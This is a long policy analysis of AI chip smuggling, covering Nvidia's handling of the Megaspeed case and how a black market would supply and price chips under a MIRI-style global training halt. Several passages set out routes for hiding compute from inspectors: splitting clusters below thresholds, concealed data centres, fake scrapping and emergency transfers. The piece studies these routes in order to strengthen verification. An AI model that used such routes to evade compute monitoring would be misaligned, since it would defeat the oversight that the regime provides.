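Teter said he ordered the block in October 2025, not June, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The June date has better support, because the government's statement agrees with Nvidia's. More importantly, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers about a sales block on companies in Alice Huang's network. Server makers supply customers in Southeast Asia, so a block they don't know about might stop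 very little.

Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. An inventory error of that size is believable for a company with tens of thousands of chips. But 50 B200s equal about 125 H100e, nearly eight times the cluster size at which MIRI's draft agreement would require monitoring.

Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, matters because her company, Megaspeed, was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. He did not report the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government. In 2025 the two of them met with other Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. When Teter learned of the meeting, he understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who referred him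 to enforcement officials. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

The enforcement officials reportedly told Teter that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an open investigation. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, dates his contact with them to August 2025 (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that the inquiry stalled after he stepped in (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, 2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June inspection.

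That investigation was still open in early December 2026, with no public charges. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but a source said Nvidia is not the target (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026, *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company*). Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia is also investigating Megaspeed affiliates that it learned about only from recent press reports. If it didn't know about them earlier, it couldn't have checked them before they received its chips.

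To find out what the government told Nvidia, Senator Tim Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every "is informed" letter issued since January 2025. If officials suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never formally warned Nvidia, its main supplier, they share responsibility for the later sales.

### Server makers and distributors

A server maker usually knows more than Nvidia about where a machine is going, and it earns less on each dollar of sales. In the illustration above, a 5% chance of a penalty of twice the sale price would be enough to deter it, compared with 35% for a chip designer. A well-run server maker should therefore be more cautious than a chip designer.

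That reasoning treats the company as one decision-maker. A manager whose pay or status depends on sales may gain from an order that harms the company. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly deceived the company's compliance staff. Heavier fines on companies won't stop this unless they lead to better internal checks, such as inspectors who don't report to the people making the sale.

Distributors are harder to generalise about. An honest distributor may learn little about where its chips go next, while one that joins a smuggling scheme can share in the mark-up on chips sold in China. A small distributor also has less to lose than Nvidia, since it can close and leave the authorities with little to collect. Burnham wants Congress to require closer checks on customers before goods reach the border, because export law does not stop Chinese companies from buying chips inside the United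 States.

Nvidia could do some of this policing without a new law. Server makers and distributors depend on it for chips, so it could refuse to supply companies that failed to report their customers. The threat would be most effective during a shortage, when losing Nvidia's supply would hurt these companies most and Nvidia could easily sell the chips elsewhere.

### Lobbying over rules and tracking

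Vendors also try to influence the rules they will have to follow. House Republicans say that Kessler sent Teter the proposed national security conditions for H200 sales to China in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and at Kessler's request presented the companies' position to several US agencies. The companies also asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. When the committee asked about reports that the intermediaries might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Nvidia receives the same price whichever Chinese buyer ends up with the chips, but diversion matters to a regulator that approved ByteDance and would have refused a military laboratory.

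The main dispute with Congress is over the location checks in the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

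Both statements could be sincere, since a company can know how to build a tool without knowing how it will perform on millions of chips. But other evidence supports Foster. Nvidia had already called software for location checks "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available, and Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). In an earlier letter, trade associations asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund replies that nobody can validate a tool at that scale without deploying it. A phased introduction would avoid this problem, and it could start with the foreign data centres where Nvidia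 has decided to require Fleet Intelligence.

A tracking feature might give attackers a new way into a data centre. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of the bill by the think tank CSIS, the commerce secretary would have to ensure that the required mechanisms introduced no exploitable vulnerabilities. That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't make the software secure. The bill addresses the concern better by also allowing site inspections, so an owner with secret work could keep its chips offline.

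Buyers may distrust a chip that reports its location because they worry it could later do more. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to discuss American tracking proposals and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Huang told the Senate that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. The bill forbids kill switches, which addresses part of this worry. But Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, so customers have some reason to think that further controls will follow tracking.

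Customers who dislike tracking could buy from a foreign company that doesn't require it. Huang argues that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Few customers could switch to Huawei now because its output is still small, but the argument will become stronger if Chinese production meets the optimistic forecasts for 2030. It works better against one American vendor adopting tracking alone than against a mandate, which would bind its American competitors too. It may therefore help explain why Nvidia did not require tracking sooner, but it doesn't explain why the industry opposed a mandate.

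### Vendors under a halt

A halt on large training runs would probably reduce legal demand for AI chips, even if people kept using existing models. Vendors might then hold stock built for customers who no longer wanted it. Refusing a suspicious buyer would cost a vendor much more, because it would already have paid to make the chips and almost the whole price would be gain. In the earlier formula, the margin would rise to nearly 100% for Nvidia and for a server maker with unsold machines. If the penalty were twice the sale, deterring either company would require about a 50% chance of being penalized, ten times the chance needed to deter the server maker in the earlier example.

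Inspectors could raise that chance well above 50% for new chips. MIRI's draft agreement would have them track every chip from the factory, so a vendor that secretly sold one would leave a gap in someone else's records. The vendor could no longer defend itself by saying it had believed its customer.

Chips already in warehouses when the halt began would be a bigger problem. Inspectors would at first depend on vendors to declare these chips, and on vendors' sales records to find chips already sold. Nvidia's records often don't trace chips past the server maker, so inspectors would also need records from server makers and distributors, including those with reason to hide old sales.

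Governments could reduce vendors' temptation to sell on the black market by buying their unsold stock when the halt began. If governments waited, a black-market buyer might make an offer first. At late-2025 list prices, servers containing 100,000 B300s would cost about $7 billion.

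## Where black-market chips would come from under a global halt

The best reason to think a worldwide ban would shrink the black market is that today's smugglers can always order more chips. Five American technology companies plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Smugglers need only a small share of the chips made for this boom. If investigators close one shell company, another can place an order the next month, and dealers in China can resell the chips without breaking Chinese law.

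Under a global halt, inspectors would count new chips at a handful of factories, and Chinese police could arrest dealers in smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if no new chips escape monitoring, inspectors only have to find the ones already hidden when the agreement begins. Smugglers would then have no new supply, and their stock would shrink as chips failed.

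But even a small stock could be dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued under a halt, hidden chips would become more useful faster than they wore out, and chips in storage might hardly wear out at all.

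### Chips hidden before the halt

Chips that owners hide in advance are probably the largest source. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Working from this count, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The total hidden could be higher, because known owners can also fail to declare some chips, and factories have made many more since the count.

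Anyone who expected a halt could stock up on chips during the negotiations, as Chinese buyers did with Samsung's memory before the American controls took effect. Hoarders would have an easier job than today's smugglers, because their purchases would often be legal and they would not have to lie until they were required to declare their chips.

Scher and colleagues would check declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. This should catch a company that bought 5,000 chips and declared 3,000, but would be less likely to catch a hoarder who bought through a shell company that no longer exists. Scher and colleagues also want governments to start monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect, which would give large buyers less time to hide their chips.

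Owners would have to report every covered cluster from the first day, but officials would locate and register the largest ones first. The table combines the timetable for this with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what each size of cluster looks like from outside.

| Size in H100e | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Registered by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large chillers or cooling towers | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
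| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing unusual | Year 2 | 2 years |

Most AI chips are in a few large facilities, so this order would bring most of them under monitoring quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might also give states more opportunities to hide chips. Someone with 2,000 H100e could split them into 21 sets of about 95, and officials might not look for sets that small until the second year. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to avoid registration, but officials would have to detect the split to enforce this.

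### How inspectors would search

Satellite images are good for finding large data centres, but less reliable for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A 10,000 H100e cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. But the cooling equipment for a 1,000 H100e cluster looks like that of many other commercial buildings.

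Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has only about 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but it has between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses also use around that much power.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. An operator could put the chips in a factory that already used a lot of power, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data centre with good security. Among other things, it suggests getting records from companies that supply other data-centre equipment, since a hidden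 cluster needs much more than chips.

A secret data centre may be easier to detect through the people involved than by searching for the building. It needs technicians, builders and suppliers, and any of them could report it. MIRI's draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Smaller clusters need fewer people, however, so relying on informants also becomes less effective as clusters shrink.

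Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommended relying mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. That is sound advice for new chips, but it helps less with old ones because smugglers have already falsified many of their sales records.

### Chips already smuggled into China

Under a global halt, the black market would start with the chips that had already been smuggled. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s. The top of their range may be somewhat low, since Epoch AI's range goes up to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

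Chinese police could find many of the smuggled chips, because dealers advertise fairly openly and know who their customers are. Scher and colleagues propose that police watch the repair trade and smuggling networks, and run sting operations, posing as buyers or sellers. Governments could also offer money or cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips into monitored facilities.

An owner who only wanted to run existing models might accept such an offer, since buying the chips broke no Chinese law. But the coalition's technical body would pass every declaration to the American and Chinese governments, so a Chinese company that registered smuggled chips would reveal them to the United States and risk American sanctions. The United States would probably have to promise an amnesty to get these owners to come forward.

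Even with an amnesty, officials would miss small sets of chips from dealers who kept no records, and any chips bought for secret work.

### Theft, false scrapping and repair

Black-market chips could also come from monitored data centres. Cameras would film the chips, and each country would update its register every 90 days, including serial numbers where available. If someone stole a whole server, inspectors would probably notice the gap within weeks. They might take longer if staff had left a replica in its place, as members of the group in the Supermicro case allegedly did.

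Small losses could add up because the legal stock is so large. If inspectors monitored 20 million chips and lost one in a thousand each year, the black market would gain 20,000 chips a year.

Chips would be more vulnerable while moving between sites. Owners would normally have to give 14 days' notice, so inspectors could travel with the shipment. But the draft lets owners move chips in an emergency and report it "as soon as practicable". Inspectors would then check afterwards that the transfer happened as described, so a thief with help from the owner could invent an emergency to move chips without inspectors present.

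An owner might also pretend that working chips had broken. Under the draft, officials would supervise the destruction of every broken chip, so the owner would need a substitute to destroy, which could be a dead chip marked with a working chip's serial number. Inspectors couldn't use a dead chip's secret key to verify its identity, so they would have to look for tampering or other physical evidence.

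The draft bans unauthorised salvage, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret. Buybacks would work best for registered chips, but repair shops may also have unregistered dead boards from before the halt. The shops can't make new logic dies, but they could use parts from these boards to keep hidden chips running longer. The black market might therefore shrink more slowly than chips' normal lifespan would suggest.

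### Gaming chips and small clusters

Someone who couldn't get AI chips might buy large numbers of gaming chips and modify them. In a post about covert projects, MIRI says inspectors could detect this easily. The draft covers any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so a large enough collection of gaming chips would count as a covered cluster. Sales records would show bulk orders, but might not reveal a buyer who spread purchases across many shops or bought second-hand.

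Ordinary phones and computers are a less likely source. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends a different proposal called Plan A, cites that plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could organise that many devices secretly. However, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so breaking it would require far fewer devices.

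It would be more practical to collect AI chips in sets just below the monitoring cutoff and connect them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this as a loophole in the original draft. The draft forbade such networks, but inspectors who found one small set might have had no way to show that it belonged to one.

MIRI responded by adding a memory limit. A cluster now also counts as covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's simulations, the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. It also closes most of the loophole for chips like the H20, which are slow but have a lot of memory. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes, so an owner could keep only 13 of them without monitoring, instead of 100.

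MIRI thinks a frontier-scale network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, so someone would probably report it. An inspector who found one site might be able to trace its connections to the others, although the operators could disguise their internet traffic. A network that only had to pass 10^24 FLOP could be much smaller, and fewer people would know about it.

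### Factories inside and outside the halt

Monitoring should work best at the factories. MIRI suggests that inspectors install cameras and count parts at different stages of production. They would also have to check the rejects, because a factory that made a million logic dies and reported 12% as defective when the true figure was 10% could hide 20,000 good ones. But those dies would still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, often from other companies with their own inspectors, so anyone who wanted finished chips would have to cheat at several places at once.

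Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Under MIRI's draft, the US and China would both have to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment. If better algorithms eventually made cruder chips dangerous, a simpler secret factory might be enough. That factory would probably still be easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

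How many chips could be made outside the agreement depends on which countries stay out. In a post about such countries, MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips. China's absence would matter most, because it already makes its own logic dies and some of its own memory, so a large and growing supply would go unmonitored.

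Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic dies, but many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections even though it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Supply under the three kinds of ban

The three kinds of ban would leave smugglers with different sources:

| Ban | New chips | Legal stock that people could steal from | Owners' reason to hide chips |
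|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Continue under monitoring | Large and possibly growing | Mostly to avoid inspection |
| Production ban | Stop | Large at first, then shrinking | Hidden chips become more valuable as others wear out |
| Ownership ban | Stop | Almost none after collection | Declaring a chip means losing it |

Scher and colleagues accept that a production ban would carry less risk of diversion than monitored production, though it would give up the benefits of new chips. It would also cut off only new chips, which are the easiest for inspectors to track, and would not affect the chips already hidden, which are the hardest to find. A ban makes most sense if inspectors turn out to be bad at counting factory output.

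MIRI's draft also allows a less drastic measure, an annual cap on AI chip production. Owners could replace worn-out chips and expand modestly for approved uses, so the legal stock could still grow, though slowly.

An ownership ban might leave the smallest black-market supply after ten years, because there would be no legal data centres to steal from. In the first year, though, it could leave the largest supply, because a company with $1 billion worth of chips would have a strong reason to hide some of them unless governments paid for the chips they took.

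### Chips with no lawful use

A commenter on MIRI's post about covert projects objected that a training ban would leave many "existing useless GPU chips" for criminals such as drug cartels to buy. A member of MIRI's team replied that owners could keep using monitored chips to run today's models, so the legal market would remain strong, though weaker than it is now.

The reply is fairly convincing for large data centres. CNAS found in May 2026 that AI companies consistently wanted more computing power than suppliers could deliver, so companies could probably switch many of their training chips to running existing models. The reply is less convincing for small clusters, whose owners might have to move them to another site and could decide that selling was easier.

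Some registered chips could also lose their lawful use, because the draft requires owners to switch off hardware if inspectors can't verify what it is doing. Those chips would stay under guard but earn nothing, so their owners would have more to gain from selling them illegally. Governments could reduce the temptation by buying such chips or paying owners while the chips are idle.

### Countries that stay outside

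Non-parties could supply the black market with chips they already had. Member states could search shipments at their own borders, but they would have no inspectors in the country the chips came from. A non-party could also tolerate dealers, as China does now.

MIRI's main answer is to deny these countries new hardware and wait for their existing chips to wear out. The draft would require permission to sell them even ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including those in modern phones and computers. That would put great pressure on a government to join. Members would also get access to the coalition's computing power, while non-parties could face sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage or the destruction of their AI hardware.

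Waiting for existing chips to wear out should work if a country has few of them. MIRI admits that it is vital for countries with very large numbers of chips to join the halt, because waiting for that many to wear out could take years. It expects American and Chinese economic pressure to persuade most of these countries. But North Korea developed nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, so a determined government might still refuse.

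In questions reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball asks whether a deal between only the United States and China would need capital controls to stop American investors from funding chip factories and data centres elsewhere. He also asks whether the agreement would therefore have to be global. MIRI's draft would forbid people in member states from funding banned research anywhere, but that doesn't clearly cover funding an ordinary data centre. For factories, denying equipment would probably do more than blocking investment, since nobody would be allowed to sell them the lithography machines they need. Investors could still help a country outside the agreement buy existing chips.

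### Governments that protect smugglers

A member state could also protect its own smugglers, for example by ignoring a company that kept chips off the register. To catch this, MIRI would rely on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected secret sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. During that time officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, so moving a thousand chips would be difficult.

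But the draft allows only 20 such inspections a year in each country unless the coalition's Executive Council raises the limit. That may be enough to follow up good tips but not to search thousands of buildings that might contain a small cluster.

Every challenge inspection also needs unanimous approval from the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. That country would also learn of the request before the 24 hours began, and could move the chips while the Council debated.

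MIRI expects governments that feared extinction to demand better access, and to threaten force against a country that refused. The threat would be more believable against a small country than against China or the United States, which have nuclear weapons. A veto by either would still look suspicious, and the other might leave the agreement and restart its own training. That possibility may give both a stronger reason to allow inspections than the draft's formal rules do.

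## Who would buy chips if training were illegal

Demand for black-market chips depends on what buyers can earn or do with them. A Chinese company that trains a model on smuggled chips today can sell the model openly, because training is lawful in China and customers have little reason to ask what hardware the company used. DeepSeek, which has reportedly trained on smuggled Blackwells, lets anyone download its models.

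Under MIRI's draft agreement, the model itself could be evidence of a crime. Inspectors reviewing the code for a mid-sized training run would check it against a whitelist of approved methods. An unapproved method would suggest that someone had done banned research. Customers might also become suspicious of a model far better than anything trained before the halt.

A seller could claim that a modestly improved illegal model was legal, because legal models could still get better within the draft's training limits. But the models that customers would pay most for would be the hardest to explain this way. A training ban should therefore hurt chip buyers who have to show customers their models much more than those who can use a model in private.

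### What each kind of buyer would pay

Commercial developers would probably pay much less for smuggled chips than they do now, because they need customers and investors. Moving abroad might not help, since MIRI wants countries in the halt to ban imports of AI services from countries outside it. MIRI concedes that companies in those outside countries could make huge profits by getting close to superintelligence, and wouldn't have to pay for the damage if it went wrong. Import bans would reduce those profits but not end them. A company that didn't sell its model, such as a trading firm, might even pay more than today, because its competitors would be stuck with older models.

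Some researchers would have a new reason to buy chips, because they would need hidden ones to test banned methods at a larger scale. MIRI cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI algorithms needed less computing power than 16 H100s, and that a similar share needed less than 10^22 FLOP for their experiments. A researcher could therefore often develop a banned method on legal, unmonitored chips, but inspectors would read the code for any larger run in a monitored data centre.

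Companies that only want cheap, unmonitored capacity to run existing models would pay less for hidden chips, since legal chips would do the same work. A company might pay a little extra to keep trade secrets from inspectors. These buyers mostly want low prices, so they might return to the black market if hidden chips became cheaper than monitored ones.

Governments could pay more than private buyers. They can use a model for spying or weapons without selling it, and they can often protect a secret project from their own police. A government with large data centres would not need smugglers, so the most likely buyers are governments outside the halt that have few chips and no legal way to get more.

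A training ban would change little for most criminal groups. A gang that uses AI for fraud can run a freely available model on a few chips.

People who want superintelligence for its own sake don't need to buy smuggled chips now, because some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. After a ban, they would have to build it themselves or pay someone else to. They wouldn't need revenue, so a lack of legal customers wouldn't discourage them. At 2024 black-market prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $50 million, which a few very rich people could afford.

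### What enforcement does to prices and spending

Economists have studied what happens when governments punish people who sell something that others still want. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, use drugs as their main example. In their basic model sellers compete until, on average, they only break even, so the price has to cover the goods that police confiscate as well as the penalties:

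*price = (cost of the good + cost of avoiding detection + chance of getting caught × penalty) ÷ (1 − chance of getting caught)*

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, the smuggler spends $10,000 on shell companies and false papers, and the penalty is $60,000 per chip. With a 25% chance of getting caught, the price is about $73,000, and with a 50% chance, it is $140,000. Smugglers break even on average at either price, but one who escapes makes $100,000 on each chip at the higher price instead of $33,000. Becker and colleagues add that the people who sold the good when it was legal tend to leave, and people better at evading or bribing the police replace them.

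How much buyers cut back depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If it is below 1, demand is inelastic, and buyers spend more in total after a price rise even though they buy less. Becker and colleagues report that estimates for illegal drugs centre on about 0.5, though they vary a lot.

The table shows what would happen if the price of smuggled chips tripled. In the last two rows, buyers also face penalties of their own, which they consider as bad as paying the tripled price a second time.

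| Compared with before | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold at triple the price | 58% | 19% |
| Total spending at triple the price | 173% | 58% |
| Chips sold if buyers also face penalties | 41% | 7% |
| Total spending if buyers also face penalties | 122% | 20% |

The first two rows resemble today's export controls, since the United States mainly prosecutes sellers and a buyer in China has little to fear from local police. A halt would look more like the last two rows. Penalties for buyers reduce sales without raising the amount smugglers receive for each chip. With an elasticity of 0.5, total spending would fall below its starting level if buyers saw the penalties as equivalent to an added charge of more than twice the smuggler's price.

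Nobody appears to have measured how demand for smuggled chips responds to price. Companies that run existing models are probably sensitive to price, since they can switch to monitored chips. Anyone planning a forbidden training run would probably keep buying as prices rose, at least until they ran out of money. A ban would drive away mostly the price-sensitive buyers, so the remaining demand would be less sensitive to price than demand is now.

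The basic model also assumes that sellers can get more of the good at the same cost. That fits smugglers who can order more servers, but under a halt, smugglers would mainly sell chips hidden beforehand. The price would then depend on how many chips there were and how badly the remaining buyers wanted them. It could even fall if most of today's customers stopped buying and tried to sell their own chips.

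### Three ways a black market can be larger

People who disagree about whether a ban would enlarge the black market may be measuring different things. If the price tripled and the price elasticity of demand was 0.5, buyers would get 42% fewer chips but spend 73% more on them. Inspectors who wanted fewer hidden chips would consider that progress, even though it would be a failure for police who wanted to weaken criminal organisations.

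How much a black market endangers a halt depends on who has the chips and how many are in one place. One percent of the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate, is equivalent to 6,600 H100s. In one data centre, those chips could reach the draft's training limit in under two days. They would pose hardly any danger if they were spread among 400 owners who used them to run old models. A market could therefore shrink by 99% and become more dangerous, if the remaining chips went to someone who wanted to train a model.

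This also changes which sellers the police should pursue. Becker and colleagues recommend pursuing small, weak suppliers, because driving them out raises the price, while targeting the most efficient ones mostly reduces their profits. Under a halt, the police would do better to look for the rare dealer who could deliver a thousand chips to one customer.

### Whether restraint raises the prize

A secret developer might gain more from a powerful model if everyone else had stopped. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause could go wrong, including work going underground or moving to "less scrupulous actors", and parties to an agreement starting covert programmes. MIRI concedes that if only some countries joined a halt, the most responsible developers would slow down while the reckless ones raced ahead.

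Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts illustrative numbers on the temptation. In this model of two rival countries, each country's payoff is:

*chance of avoiding catastrophe × (ordinary value + share of control × strategic value) − development cost*

Ordinary value is 1 and strategic value is 4. Gan says these two figures aren't based on evidence, so they only illustrate the argument and don't predict anything.

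| What the country does | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and its rival does too | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races against its rival | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Secretly develops while its rival pauses | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses while its rival secretly develops | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The argument is right that a rival's restraint makes developing AI more valuable, since it raises the payoff from 1.0 to 3.2. But a country that keeps the agreement already gets 2.5, so it would gain only 0.7 by cheating, even if it weren't caught. If its rival catches it in time, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection is therefore enough to make cheating worse than complying. If other countries also punished the cheater until it was left with nothing, 22% would be enough.

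Deterrence would have to be much stronger for a group that had no share of control under the agreement. Gan doesn't model such a group, but with the same numbers the group would get 0.9 from a peaceful pause and 3.2 from a successful secret project. If getting caught left it with nothing, the chance of detection would have to be about 72% to deter it. That assumes an undetected project would succeed, which is far less likely for a criminal gang than for a major government.

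The temptation to cheat can also grow over time. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. At the start it would need 12 months to catch its paused rival. Two years later it would need less than six, and the monitoring required to deter it would cost more than either country was willing to pay. This mainly applies to governments that could secretly redirect their legal data centres. Someone who depended on a fixed stock of hidden chips wouldn't gain computing power this way, though better algorithms would still help.

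Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that when the leading country pauses, a laggard can be tempted to try to overtake it. In this case, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe. The laggard is tempted only if it thinks losing control of AI would be bad but not bad enough to outweigh the chance of winning. If losing control seems bad enough, both countries prefer to pause.

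Fast verification could reduce the advantage a country gains by leaving an agreement first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this argument in response to the criticism that the advantage would be too large. If the other countries notice almost immediately, they can restart their own work before the defector builds much of a lead. This works for chips that inspectors already monitor, but it does little about black-market chips, because using them triggers no warning.

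How much a secret project could gain also depends on whether legal development continues. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would let transparent projects keep advancing for several years before a pause. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, write that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the legal ones. Under MIRI's halt, a secret project with that much computing power would need two and a half years for a training run that once took a leading laboratory a month, but it could still end up ahead because everyone else had stopped.

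### Drug cartels and scarce expertise

The commenter who warned MIRI about useless chips also asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels have a lot of money and are interested in unusual weapons, and governments have failed to defeat them for long. The commenter thought a decisive advantage over everyone else would look very tempting if all other developers had stopped, and that a surprising number of AI researchers would be willing to join.

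A member of MIRI's team compared the problem of cartels to keeping weapons of mass destruction out of the wrong hands. Few people know how to develop frontier AI, and most of them would face strong pressure from friends and colleagues not to work for a cartel. Governments could also intervene, as they do against terrorist recruitment.

The argument about expertise applies strongly to anyone who wants to push AI beyond what it can do now. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The post's author guesses that without the top 500 researchers, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. But a cartel that only wanted to exceed the draft's training limit could follow published methods and would need much less original research.

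Expertise is also becoming a weaker barrier. When MIRI published the post in November 2025, its author thought AI systems were not yet good enough to drive AI research, and warned that verification would be harder if they got that good. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of that research at the leading laboratories. A cartel could run a downloadable model on a few unmonitored chips to do some of the work of experts it couldn't hire.

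MIRI's other proposals would make experts harder to recruit. Member states would pay former AI developers to do safer research, so a secret project would have to offer them more. Anyone who did banned research would risk arrest, even after moving to a country outside the halt. The draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers would especially help people with reason to fear their employer. In questions reprinted by Marginal Revolution, however, Dean Ball asks whether the United States would have to revoke researchers' passports, and points out that such controls are common in autocracies.

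Severe enforcement might deter a cartel less than a government, because a cartel has no national economy to sanction and its leaders already risk prison or death. But they also have a profitable business to protect. Since enforcement could extend to destroying AI hardware, a training project could bring them far more trouble than drug smuggling does. Selling hidden chips would probably be safer and more profitable than training on them, so cartels seem more likely to enlarge the black market as dealers than as final customers.

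### Buyers who believe the warning

Someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to build it, even if their rivals were far behind. Most people are less certain. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of their model, racing is worthwhile for a developer who is sure to win unless catastrophe strikes, as long as catastrophe is less than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. A buyer who thought it was only twice as bad would still want the chips.

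A halt would need leaders who took the danger seriously, so the governments that joined would be less tempted to cheat than governments are now. The black market would attract the people those governments had failed to convince. One such buyer with enough chips could cause the disaster the halt was meant to prevent, so persuading most people would reduce the number of buyers more than it reduced the danger.

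Believing that AI is very risky also doesn't stop everyone from building it. Scher and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and that Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Both run companies that develop AI. Musk has indicated that he does so because he believes superintelligence would be built even without him. A halt that people trusted would remove that reason, but rumours of a secret project could bring it back.

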